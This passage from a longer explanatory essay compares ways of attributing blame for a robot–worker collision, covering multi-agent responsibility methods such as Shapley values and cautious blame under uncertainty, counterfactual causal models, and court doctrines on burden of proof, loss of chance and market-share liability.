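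Data about other workers can help answer both questions, one more fully than the other. If the site's managers assign robots with and without horns at random and count the collisions over enough encounters, they would find a risk of about 0.20 with a horn and 0.45 without one. The investigator needs only these two risks to calculate the blameworthiness of 0.25, provided that the worker in this case resembles the others. But no worker can meet a silent robot and a sounding one at the same moment, so the investigator cannot tell from the counts how many of the workers who stepped out after silence would have waited after a horn. The counts alone are only enough to place the two thirds within a range.

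## Estimating the missing strategies and bounding the blame

An investigator can estimate the worker's policy, the probability that he takes each action in each situation, by watching many encounters. At the crossing, the policy is to step out with probability 0.45 after silence and 0.20 after a horn. Such estimates have errors, and even an exact policy does not determine an individual worker's strategy. One response is to estimate whatever the data allow and limit each agent's blame to what is justified given the remaining uncertainty.

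### Dividing a loss among a team

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply this idea to agents who share a goal. They write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward the agents can expect if they follow the policies $\pi$, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. If $\pi^b$ stands for the policies the agents actually followed and $\pi^*$ for the best ones they could have followed together, their *inefficiency* is

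$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b).$$

Blame is this loss divided among the agents. For a group $S$, let $\Delta_S$ be the largest improvement its members could have achieved by changing their policies while everyone else kept theirs.

A collision at the crossing counts as −1 and any other outcome as 0. The expected result is −0.45 with a silent robot and would have been 0 if the worker always waited, so the inefficiency is 0.45. As before, the robot alone could have recovered 0.25 of this, and the worker alone, or both together, could have recovered all of it. These comparisons hold fixed the worker's policy, not his recorded step, so he is less likely to step out when the horn sounds.

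Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five ways of turning such gains into blame:

| Method | An agent's blame | Robot | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | what the agent could have gained alone | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value | what the agent adds to a group, averaged over all orders of joining | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| Banzhaf index | what the agent adds to a group, averaged over all groups | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
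| Average participation | a share of what each of its groups could have gained, averaged over all groups | 0.158 | 0.225 | 0.383 |
| Max-efficient rationality | part of the largest total that gives no group more than it could have gained | 0 to 0.25 | the rest | 0.45 |

The Shapley value is the rule that Friedenberg and Halpern used to divide a group's blame. For $n$ agents, its formula here is

$$\beta_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}}-\Delta_S\big).$$

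The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$. With two agents it is always one half, so the robot and the worker get the same shares as in Friedenberg and Halpern's calculation.

Marginal contribution assigns 0.70 of blame for a loss of 0.45 because it double-counts the 0.25 that either agent could have recovered. Max-efficient rationality avoids this but doesn't determine how to split the total, so the investigator needs another rule to break ties.

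Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of attributing blame can do all four of the following: divide the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, give no blame to agents who make no difference, and never raise an agent's blame for improving its own policy. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. They score 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. They score 0 if both choose 0, and 0.9 for every other pair of choices.

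If both agents choose 0, either one alone could have raised the score to 2, so each bears a blame of 1. If the first agent chooses 1 instead, the score rises to 0.9. The second agent then bears no blame because it can no longer raise the score: every pair that includes a 1 scores 0.9. The first agent bears the whole remaining loss of 1.1, so its blame has increased even though its choice improved the result.

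The Shapley value meets the first three conditions, so it must fail the fourth, as a simulation on an eight-by-eight grid shows. One agent steers towards a goal worth 1 point, past squares that carry a half-point penalty, but it may be wrong about the penalty for some squares. A second agent can override it, at a penalty of 0.05 points each time, and decides when to do so using a model of the first agent. If that model is accurate, the second agent is doing as well as it can with the partner it has, and it ought to receive the least blame. It did under marginal contribution and average participation. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it received less blame with certain inaccurate models than with the accurate one.

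Marginal contribution has the opposite weakness, which appears when agents need to act together. In another simulation, four agents with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 choose between two levels at each step, and the team scores only if the total weight on the lower level reaches a threshold. All four always choose the upper level. Thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10 mean that at least one, two, three or four agents would have to change. The weights and thresholds imply the following totals, as percentages of the loss:

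| Fewest agents who must change | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 125 | 33 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 7 | 0 |

When two agents have to change together, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign no blame. This is the same responsibility gap as in the passive test, but measured in points. The Shapley value has no such gap, which is a good reason to use it for explaining a loss, though not necessarily for setting penalties.

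All five methods judge agents only by results. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem, using the example of two drivers who collide at a junction. One driver ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision. The other obeyed every rule but would probably have avoided it by breaking the speed limit. Judged by results, the second driver deserves more blame.

### Giving agents the benefit of the doubt

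When the investigator has only estimates, Triantafyllou and colleagues let her use an *uncertainty set*. For each situation, it contains all the action probabilities consistent with the data. She might build it from confidence intervals.

They then require that no agent receive more blame than it would if the policies were known. They call this *Blackstone consistency*, after the English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To satisfy it, the investigator calculates an agent's blame under every policy in the set and takes the lowest figure. This protects the agent only if the true policy is in the set.

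Suppose the site has run silent robots for years, so the risk after silence is well established at 0.45. It fitted horns only last month, so the risk after a horn can only be estimated as between 0.10 and 0.30. The horn therefore lowers the risk by between 0.15 and 0.35. By marginal contribution, the robot's cautious blame is the lower figure, 0.15. Using the middle of the range would set the blame at 0.25, which is too high if the true risk after a horn is 0.30.

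The Shapley value works in the same way, although the two agents' lowest figures come from different policies:

| Risk after a horn | Robot | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| Cautious blame | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.35 |

The robot's blame is calculated on the favorable assumption that horns work badly, while the worker's is calculated on the equally favorable assumption that they work well. These assumptions cannot both be true, so 0.10 of the loss is assigned to nobody. The investigator could avoid this by picking one policy from the set and using it for everyone. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest the policy under which the team performs best, which ensures that the total never exceeds the true loss. But every row of the table has the same total, so an investigator following this rule might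 select the first row and assign the robot 0.175 when its true share was 0.075.

The second set of simulations used estimates of the agents' policies, with errors of up to 0.20 on the grid and up to 0.10 for the four agents, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The four agents had a new task here, to split evenly between the two levels. Dividing blame by the best estimate typically blamed an agent too much, and the excess grew with the error. The cautious Shapley value never blamed an agent too much, but it left more of the loss unassigned as the error grew. It also took about 92 seconds for the four agents, compared with 2 for the ordinary Shapley value.

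Cautious average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with known policies, although it assigned less in total than the cautious Shapley value. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality dropped to zero even at fairly small errors. This could also happen at the crossing. If the risk after silence were also uncertain by 0.10, it could be as low as 0.35 while the risk after a horn was as high as 0.30, and the robot's cautious blame would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. If both risks were uncertain by 0.125, its cautious blame would be 0.

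Balancing fairness and deterrence is difficult here. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that agents who receive too little blame have less reason to behave well. A worse problem arises if an agent can influence what the investigator knows, so the rule is safer when whoever benefits from the uncertainty did not create it. For example, a manufacturer that never tests its horns keeps the uncertainty set wide, and if the set allows for a horn risk of 0.45 or more, the robot's cautious blame is 0.

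### When some of the uncertainty has no probabilities

An uncertainty set attaches no probabilities to the policies inside it. An investigator may therefore have good probabilities for some matters and none for others, a situation that Heitzig and Hiller examined in a 2020 paper on degrees of responsibility. Suppose the site employs both regular workers and contractors, and nobody knows in what proportion:

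| | Risk if the robot is silent | Risk if it sounds its horn |
|---|---|---|
| Regular worker | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Contractor | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The robot could not tell regular workers from contractors, and it stayed silent. Silence raised the risk by 0.35 for a regular worker and lowered it by 0.25 for a contractor. A cautious investigator would not blame the robot, because silence may have been the better choice.

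She would reach a different conclusion by comparing the worst cases. The worst risk is 0.45 with silence and 0.30 with the horn, so silence was worse by 0.15. The horn is also better if she compares the largest possible mistakes, since silence could be worse than the horn by 0.35, and the horn worse than silence by only 0.25. She doesn't need a probability for the kind of worker in either comparison, but she has to assume that a robot ought to guard against the worst, which a cautious rule for assigning blame does not require.

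Sometimes a rough figure is enough. If a proportion $q$ of the workers are regulars, silence raised the overall risk by $0.35q-0.25(1-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is above 5/12. An investigator who knows only that most of the workers are regulars can conclude that the robot should have sounded its horn.

### A known policy still leaves the strategy open

Suppose the horn has also been in use for years, and the two risks are exactly 0.45 and 0.20. The investigator then knows the workers' policy perfectly, but can only bound the probability that the horn would have prevented the collision.

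Let $q$ now be the proportion of workers who would step out either way. Since 0.45 of workers step out after silence, a proportion $0.45-q$ would have stopped for the horn. Since 0.20 step out after a horn, a proportion $0.20-q$ would step out only if it startled them. No proportion can be negative, so $q$ lies between 0 and 0.20. Among the workers who step out after silence, the fraction who would have stopped for the horn is

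$$\frac{0.45-q}{0.45},$$

which lies between 0.56 and 1. These are a special case of bounds that Tian and Pearl derived in 2000. If $r_s$ is the risk after silence and $r_h$ the risk after a horn, the probability that the horn would have prevented the collision is at least $\max(0,(r_s-r_h)/r_s)$ and at most $\min(1,(1-r_h)/r_s)$.

The following four populations have the same policy:

| Assumption | wait/wait | wait/step | step/wait | step/step | Probability that the horn would have prevented the collision |
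|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horn startles nobody into stepping out | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| The probabilities used in the previous section | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| The two responses are independent | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Nobody steps out in both situations | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

Observing more encounters would not help the investigator choose between these rows, because the expected counts are the same in every row. The probability is lowest when the horn never startles anyone because the overall risk after a horn is fixed at 0.20, so each worker whom the horn would startle replaces one who would have ignored it. The more startled workers there are, the more of the others must have stopped for the horn.

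The third row matters if workers have no settled response to horns. A worker who decides each time as if at random has no strategy for the investigator to discover. She can say only that he would have waited with probability 0.80.

The bounds depend on several assumptions. This worker must be typical of the workers in the counts. Whether a robot in the data sounded its horn must not have depended on how the worker was likely to respond. If robots tended to stay silent when a worker was looking straight at them, the workers in the silent encounters would be unusually attentive, and the two risks would not be comparable. A horn in one encounter must also not affect what workers do in another.

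The investigator must also know the two risks exactly. If the risk after a horn could be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30, the lower bound falls to 0.15/0.45, or one third, while the upper bound stays at 1. The cautious blame of 0.15 is the smallest amount by which silence could have raised the risk, as assessed before the encounter. Dividing it by 0.45, the probability of a collision after silence, gives the lower bound of one third.

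### Choosing a causal model

An investigator who wants a single number has to assume something about how a worker's responses in different situations go together. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, do this with a structural causal model, which is a set of equations saying how each event depends on earlier ones. The setting in their title is one where several agents act over time and each sees only part of what is going on. They write an agent's action as

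$$A = g(I,U),$$

where $I$ is the information the agent is acting on and $U$ is random noise. Once $U$ has a definite value, the equation gives the agent's action for any information it might have had at that moment. A policy together with a value for the noise therefore amounts to a strategy. To find out what would have happened if the robot had sounded its horn, the investigator keeps the noise as it was, changes the robot's action and runs the equations again.

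Different equations can produce the same policy but give different results, as the four rows of the table do. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a *Gumbel-Max* model, introduced by Oberst and Sontag. In this model, the agent draws a random number for each action, adds it to the logarithm of that action's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. The random numbers stay the same whatever information the agent has, so a change of situation can switch the agent to a new action only if it makes that action more likely relative to the old one.

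At the crossing, the horn makes stepping out less likely, so under this model it never startles a worker into stepping out. The probability that the horn would have prevented the collision is then 0.56, as in the first row of the table, which is the most favourable to the robot. The model is a reasonable default where nobody has heard of a horn startling someone into stepping out. On a site where this does happen, the model gives the wrong answer, and no count of collisions would reveal the mistake.

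Modelling the agents' policies fixes a problem with holding their recorded moves fixed. In an example from the 2022 paper, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the man dies. A widely used definition of causation by Halpern and Pearl lets an investigator change the bodyguard's move while holding the assassin's fixed. With the poison still in the wine, an antidote there would have saved the man, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of his death. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues give a new definition under which only the assassin's action is a cause.

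They also revise the measure of degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a drink and takes the first. If he would have used the second had he skipped the first, preventing the death requires two changes to his conduct, so his degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1/2. If he would have given up after one chance, it is 1. The revised measure gives 1 in both cases, so being more determined does not reduce an assassin's responsibility.

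To see how much such changes matter, they simulated a card game in which two agents play as a team against two opponents. In each round, the players bid cards for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. For each hand size from four to eight cards, they examined 50 games that the agents failed to win. With six cards each, the two agents make 12 moves in total. In most of these six-card games, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted at least two of the 12 moves as causes even though the agent making the move would have had different information in the alternative game. Correcting for these errors substantially changed the agents' responsibility.

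Even a simple game's outcome can have many causes. In one five-round game, everyone matched every prize and drew 0–0. Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 minimal sets of changes that would have let the agents win. The first agent could have opened with either of two other cards, and the second with any of three. As the researchers accounted for more of this detail, most of the responsibility moved from the first agent to the second. The researchers knew every policy and every random draw in these games, so the differences in responsibility came entirely from how they counted the causes.

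### When the noise is unknown

An investigator cannot observe the noise in a worker's decision, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, randomly draw noise values that would have produced the record. They calculate each agent's degree of responsibility for each draw and average the results.

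At the crossing, the robot's average is the proportion of draws in which the worker would have waited after a horn. Over many draws, it approaches 0.56 under the Gumbel-Max model and 0.80 if his two responses are independent. Averaging accounts for the unknown noise, but the investigator still has to choose the model.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on three card games, again using games the agents had lost. When they gave their search program the noise, it almost always found the exact degrees of responsibility. It needed at most 420,000 simulated steps for games of Euchre with ten cards each, while checking every combination could take more than 10 billion.

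When the noise was unknown, the experiments used ten draws per game. In more than three quarters of the runs, every agent's estimated degree of responsibility was within 0.25 of the correct value. The best results were for the bidding game with nine cards, where 86% of the runs came within 0.15. More computing would not have removed the remaining errors, because the record did not contain enough information about the noise. The results also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the Gumbel-Max model produced both the estimates and the correct answers, so the errors do not reflect the effect of choosing the wrong model for real people.

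### The 2026 Shapley framework

Mu and Najib's May 2026 framework still takes everyone's policies (which they call strategies) as given. Their calculation starts from the probability of the outcome when a group keeps its actual policies and everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely.

If the agents' reward is −1 for the outcome and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value divides the blame the same way here as in the 2021 approach, which measures how much a group could have gained while everyone else kept their policies. That gain is the actual probability of the outcome minus its probability when only the others keep their policies. The divisions match because the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which agents can join, which gives the same result whether we count from the first to join or the last.

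The example of the two vehicles at the snowy junction confirms this. Acting alone, the first could have lowered the risk of a collision by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. Together, they could have lowered it by 0.88. From these reductions, the 2021 formula gives the same shares as Mu and Najib's, 0.64 and 0.24. The newer framework therefore also has the weakness that an agent can improve its policy and receive more responsibility.

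Widening the outcome to include more events can lower an agent's responsibility under Mu and Najib's formula, although they also claim that this never happens when the wider outcome is avoidable. Suppose a delivery cart can take a route on which it breaks a crate half the time, or a route on which it never breaks a crate but scratches a wall 40% of the time. If it takes the first, its responsibility is 0.5 for breaking a crate, but only 0.1 for causing damage of either kind, because the other route had a 0.4 risk of damage.

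The paper also gives a method for predicting how agents would behave if they weighed their own rewards against the responsibility they might incur. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. An investigator who used these predictions in place of the missing policies would be assuming that the agents had these goals and acted on them, but a worker who steps in front of a robot may not have weighed rewards against responsibility at all. The worked example is also unreliable, because its formula for the collision probability gives 0 when neither vehicle brakes, while an earlier calculation in the same paper gives 1.

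The investigator is better off estimating the worker's policy from data. Since the two Shapley divisions agree, she can add the 2021 cautious rule to the 2026 framework without changing the sums. If the risk after a horn is between 0.10 and 0.30, the robot's responsibility is at least 0.075 and the worker's is at least 0.275.

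## How courts decide what a person would have done

Courts have to reach a verdict even when nobody can establish what would have happened, so they decide in advance which side loses if the doubt remains. That side has the *burden of proof*. In most civil cases, the claimant (the person suing) must show that each disputed fact is more likely true than not. English judges call this standard the balance of probability. Courts can ease the burden with a *presumption*, a conclusion they will draw unless the other side brings evidence against it.

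A robot cannot pay damages, so suppose that its owner, who also employs the worker, negligently sent it out without a horn. The worker steps into its path, suffers a £90,000 loss and sues. The owner replies that the worker would have stepped out even if the robot had sounded a horn. On the earlier probabilities, there is a two-thirds chance that a horn would have stopped him.

### The missing safety belt

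In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol and Co Ltd* (1962), a steel erector fell seventy feet to his death from a tower. His employers had broken a statutory duty by not providing a safety belt, and his widow sued them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court for civil cases, held that she had to prove both the breach and that it had caused his death. The judges therefore had to infer what he would have done if his employers had provided a belt. There was strong evidence that he would not have worn it, so she lost. The judges also rejected the argument that the employers should have urged him to wear a belt, because they had no duty to do so.

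Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought this burden was usually easier to meet than it sounded. If general practice or a regulation requires a safety appliance, a court can assume that the appliance is of some use, that a reasonable man would use it, and that the injured man was reasonable. In practice, the employer then has to produce evidence that the injured man would not have used it. Lord Reid added that it rarely matters who started with the burden once all the evidence is in, because the court then decides which account is more probable.

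If regulations required a horn, the worker could begin by proving only that the robot had none and that it hit him. The court would provisionally assume that his strategy was wait/step, not step/step. The owner could answer with evidence that he habitually walked in front of sounding robots, and he would then lose, as the widow did. If there is no evidence about him in particular and the court accepts the figure of two thirds, he recovers the full £90,000. (Courts do not always accept statistics about other people as proof about one person.)

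A safety belt can protect a worker only if he wears it, so a court can ask separately whether he would have worn it and whether it would have saved him. The UK Supreme Court did this in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016). A home carer had slipped on an icy path on her way to a client, and her employer had not given her anti-slip attachments for her shoes. The trial judge believed her when she said she would have used them. The Supreme Court held that it is then normally reasonable to infer that the lack of equipment contributed to the injury, because the safety regulations count equipment as suitable only if it makes injury highly unlikely, so far as practicable. The judges found this inference harder under the employer's general duty of care, which doesn't include that definition.

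The worker at the crossing would struggle to use the same inference. A horn can prevent a collision only if he responds to it, and even with a horn the risk of collision is 0.20, which is too high to call "highly unlikely". He needs either evidence about how people respond to horns or a presumption.

### Presuming that people heed warnings

In many American states, if a manufacturer failed to give an adequate warning, the court presumes that the injured person would have followed one, and the manufacturer has to produce evidence that he would not have. This *heeding presumption* grew out of a comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The comment was meant to protect sellers who gave warnings, by letting them reasonably assume that people would read and heed them. Courts then applied the same assumption against sellers who had given no warning.

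In *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), a case about a worker exposed to asbestos, the Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted the presumption that the injured person would have obeyed a warning. One of its reasons was that cases would otherwise depend on unreliable testimony. Almost anyone who has been injured will say that he would have obeyed a warning, and he may sincerely believe it.

The presumption's purpose is to decide who must bring evidence, so a court can use it without believing that everyone reads labels. Still, people often ignore warnings, and some states reject the presumption. At the crossing, it makes no difference if everyone accepts the figure of two thirds, because the worker would win anyway. If nobody has a figure, the worker wins only with the presumption, although the court knows no more about his strategy with it than without it.

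Under the heeding presumption, uncertainty about what a person would have done counts against a manufacturer that gave no warning. The cautious approach to blame does the reverse, giving an owner who never tests horns the benefit of the doubt.

### When the missing choice belongs to someone else

In *Allied Maples Group Ltd v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered what two companies would have done. Allied Maples, a retailer, bought shops and businesses from the Gillow group for £26 million. The deal included a company that could still owe rent on other properties it had once leased if the new tenants failed to pay. Gillow's solicitors deleted a warranty that would have protected Allied Maples against this. Allied Maples' own solicitors negligently failed to explain the risk, and several of the new tenants later defaulted.

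Allied Maples could have avoided the loss only if it had asked for protection and Gillow had agreed to give it. The court treated these two hypothetical choices differently. Allied Maples had to prove on the balance of probability that it would have asked. If it did, the judge's remaining doubt on that point would not reduce its damages. For Gillow's response, Allied Maples had to show only a "real or substantial" chance of agreement, not a speculative one. That chance could be less than 50%, and the judge would value it when assessing damages.

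Lawyers call this a claim for *loss of a chance*. The Court of Appeal relied on earlier cases, including one in which a woman's solicitors missed the deadline for starting her claim. She received £2,000, two thirds of what the claim would have been worth if she had been certain to win.

To apply this rule at the crossing, suppose that the owner had hired a safety consultant, who negligently failed to recommend a horn. The collision costs the owner £90,000, and it sues the consultant. The owner must prove that it would probably have fitted a horn if advised to. The worker is now a third party, so his response counts as a chance, and the owner recovers two thirds of its loss. The two claims concern the same response by the same person, but they produce different awards:

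| Probability that a horn would have stopped the worker | Worker's claim against the owner | Owner's claim against the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | £0 | £30,000 |
| 0.49 | £0 | £44,100 |
| 0.51 | £90,000 | £45,900 |
| 2/3 | £90,000 | £60,000 |
| 0.90 | £90,000 | £81,000 |

The jump between the second and third rows troubled Lord Reid in *Davies v Taylor*, a case that the Court of Appeal discussed at length. A widow who had left her husband shortly before he died sought compensation for the support she would have received if they had reconciled. Lord Reid saw little difference between a probability of 51% and one of 49%, and he refused to decide her claim by asking whether a reconciliation was more likely than not. He reasoned that a person can prove that a past event happened but not that a future event will happen. The widow still lost because her prospects were only speculative.

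It is hard to see why this reasoning should stop at the claimant's own conduct, since the worker's response to a horn that never sounded is not a past event either. One possible justification is that claimants can testify about themselves and face cross-examination, while third parties are often unavailable or unable to help. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith suspected that Gillow could not have said whether it would have agreed, because the answer depended on how strong each side thought its bargaining position was.

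But the rule does not depend on whether the person can testify. In another case, a man had died without taking a legal step that would have preserved some property for his estate. The trial judge deducted about 10% from the damages because the man might not have taken the step even if his solicitor had advised him properly. Stuart-Smith thought there should have been no deduction. The estate stood in the man's place, so his choice counted as the claimant's own, even though he, like an absent company, could not be cross-examined.

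English courts also distinguish between chances that depend on people's choices and chances that depend on their bodies. According to Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal clarifies loss of chance in negligence claims*, two judges in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) endorsed the *Allied Maples* principle. But in that case the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient whose doctor had failed to diagnose his cancer, which reduced his chance of survival. He could not show that prompt treatment would probably have cured him. A formula for blame can assign probabilities to both another agent's strategy and a patient's disease, but English courts have not treated the two alike.

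### What each rule gets wrong

Imagine ninety collisions like the worker's, each with a loss of £90,000. If the probability is two thirds, a horn would have prevented sixty of them, and nobody can tell which sixty. A court could pay every worker in full because the probability is above one half, or pay each of them two thirds:

| | Full award above one half | Proportional award |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | £8.1 million | £5.4 million |
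| Paid to workers whom a horn would not have stopped | £2.7 million | £1.8 million |
| Shortfall for workers whom a horn would have stopped | £0 | £1.8 million |
| Total of all errors | £2.7 million | £3.6 million |

Under the proportional rule, the owner pays in total for exactly the harm the missing horn caused, but every individual award is wrong. The threshold rule gets sixty awards right and thirty wrong, and its errors add up to a smaller sum. A judge who cares most about deciding each case correctly has a reason to prefer the threshold rule, while one who wants owners to pay for the harm they cause has a reason to prefer the proportional rule.

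Now suppose a horn would have prevented only thirty of the ninety collisions. Under the threshold rule, no worker can prove his case, so the owner pays nothing and has no financial reason to fit a horn. Under the proportional rule, each worker receives £30,000 and the owner pays £2.7 million, which again matches the harm from the collisions a horn would have prevented.

The threshold has the advantage of requiring less information than a proportional award. The two collision risks alone place the probability between 0.56 and 1. That whole range is above one half, so the worker wins his claim against the owner, but a proportional award could be anything from £50,000 to £90,000. If the range runs from one third to 1, however, the threshold doesn't settle the claim, and the court has to rely on the burden of proof.

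### When nobody knows who did it

The cases so far concern what someone would have done. Courts can also lack evidence of what someone actually did, and three decisions of the Supreme Court of California show how courts then shift the burden of proof.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third, and a shot hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The probability was one half for each hunter, so neither was more likely than not to have caused the injury, and under the ordinary rule the victim would have recovered nothing. The court instead required each hunter "to absolve himself if he can", and since neither could, it held both liable for the whole loss. FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* explains that the victim must be able to show that nobody else could have caused the injury.

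The judges observed that defendants can usually show far better than the victim which of them caused an injury. That was probably not true of the two hunters, who had fired in the same direction at the same time. The better reason for the decision is that both hunters had been careless and the victim had not, so without proof of who caused the injury, it was fairer for the hunters to pay than for the victim to bear the loss.

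The reasoning about evidence would fit a case with two robots much better. Suppose two robots belonging to different owners speed through the crossing while the crossing's camera is broken, and one of them hits the worker. Each robot's log should record whether it struck anything. An owner can use a reliable log to show that its robot didn't hit the worker, but may have to pay the full £90,000 if it has deleted the log.

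*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) went further. A patient woke from an appendicitis operation with an injured shoulder and sued the doctors and nurses who had looked after him. He had been unconscious and could not say who had done what. Unlike the hunters in *Summers*, who had both clearly been careless, no particular defendant had been shown to have done anything wrong. The court nevertheless allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had controlled his body or the equipment that might have injured him, and required them to explain their conduct.

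The argument for placing the burden on the defendants was that they had been awake and the patient had not. Otherwise, a patient's chance of compensation might depend on whether the guilty person's colleagues were willing to speak up. But the rule did not produce the missing explanation. At a second trial, the staff who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The trial judge still found against all the defendants, and the appeal court upheld the judgment in 1949. Some of them may have been telling the truth and had no part in the injury.

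The Supreme Court of California faced a much larger group of possible culprits in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell alleged that the drug had caused the tumour she developed many years later. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and nobody could identify whose product her mother had taken. Only five were parties to the appeal.

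The court declined to apply the *Summers* rule as it stood, because the company responsible might not be among the defendants. It also refused to make each company liable for what the others had done. It reasoned that copying one another's tests and marketing did not amount to a common plan, and that it would be unfair to hold a company responsible for the whole industry's standards when the government had largely set them.

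Instead, the court let the claim go ahead on a new basis. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would have to pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could show that it hadn't made the DES her mother took. One company had already done this by proving that it didn't start making DES until after Sindell was born.

This is a proportional rule applied to an unknown act. Suppose 1,000 women each lose $1 million, and one company made a fifth of the drug. It pays $200,000 in each case, or $200 million in total, which is about the harm its own pills caused. Under a probability threshold of one half, it would pay nothing, because in every case some other company was probably the source.

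The four judges in the majority conceded that neither side could identify the manufacturer, mainly because so much time had passed. They placed the burden on the drug companies because they reasoned that negligent manufacturers should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim. In their view, the companies had also contributed to the loss of evidence by selling a drug with such delayed effects. The companies could insure against claims and spread the cost among their customers, and the prospect of paying would encourage them to make safer products.

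Justice Richardson, writing for the three dissenting judges, objected that a company could now be liable even if it was much more likely than not to have had no part in the injury. He also objected that the majority had not said how large a "substantial" share had to be. He is right about individual cases, and the majority's best reply is that each company's total payments will roughly match the total harm it caused. That reply depends on the drug being equally dangerous whoever made it. It would not work for the two hunters, because they fired only once at this victim and there were no other injuries to average over.

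### A penalty for withholding evidence

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) links the burden of proof more directly to what the defendant does with its evidence. It covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

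If the worker sues the robot's manufacturer under the new rules, he first has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the robot's logs or tests of how people respond to horns. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the robot was defective.

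If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. A collision with a worker who had no warning seems to meet this condition. A refusal to disclose the logs could therefore lead to a presumption that the missing horn caused the worker's injury, even without direct evidence of how he would have responded to a horn.

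A further presumption helps claimants even when the manufacturer has disclosed everything. It applies if proving the defect or the causal link would still be excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that what he alleges is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that this worker had been wearing ear defenders and would not have heard a horn.

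The penalty for non-disclosure applies only to evidence that the manufacturer has, so a company that never records how people react to its robots has little to withhold. The presumption for complex cases may still help the worker against such a company, but only if he can show with other evidence that his allegation is likely.

### Who pays and who is responsible

When a court presumes a fact, it has not established that the fact is true. After *Summers*, one hunter had to pay for an injury the other had caused, though nobody knew which of them had caused it. In *Sindell*, the court made the companies pay partly because they could insure themselves, which was not evidence that any of them had made the pills. If a worker wins because of a presumption, an investigator should not treat that victory as evidence that the robot could have prevented the collision, because the two strategies that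 fit the record are still as likely as they were before the trial.

If owners know that courts will hold gaps in the evidence against them, they have a reason to install cameras, keep logs and test their horns. Such a presumption may therefore give investigators much better evidence about future collisions, even if it can't reliably show what happened in a particular case.

The strength of this incentive depends on the rule. The owner of one of the two speeding robots has a lot to gain from a log that clears its robot, because without one the owner might have to pay for a collision the other robot caused. A drug company with a fifth of the market has less to gain. With perfect records, it would pay $1 million to each of the 200 women its pills had harmed, while under the market-share rule it pays $200,000 to each of 1,000 women. The total is $200 million either way, so unless its pills are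 safer than its competitors', the company has little financial reason to make them traceable.

A log of the collision can show which robot hit the worker, but not how he would have responded to a horn. An owner who expects to face a presumption therefore has a reason to collect logs of other encounters before an accident happens, and to record how this worker responds to horns.

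## Where the positions disagree

The tests and formulas described so far give very different results for the same collision. The table shows their results for the original crossing, where the robot stayed silent and the worker stepped out. All four of the worker's strategies are admissible, and the probabilities are the same as before.

| Method | Robot | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Passive test with the actual strategies | responsible if he was wait/step, not responsible if he was step/step | responsible |
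| Recorded moves fixed | not responsible | responsible |
| At least one fitting strategy | responsible, with an excuse | responsible, without an excuse |
| Every fitting strategy | not responsible | responsible |
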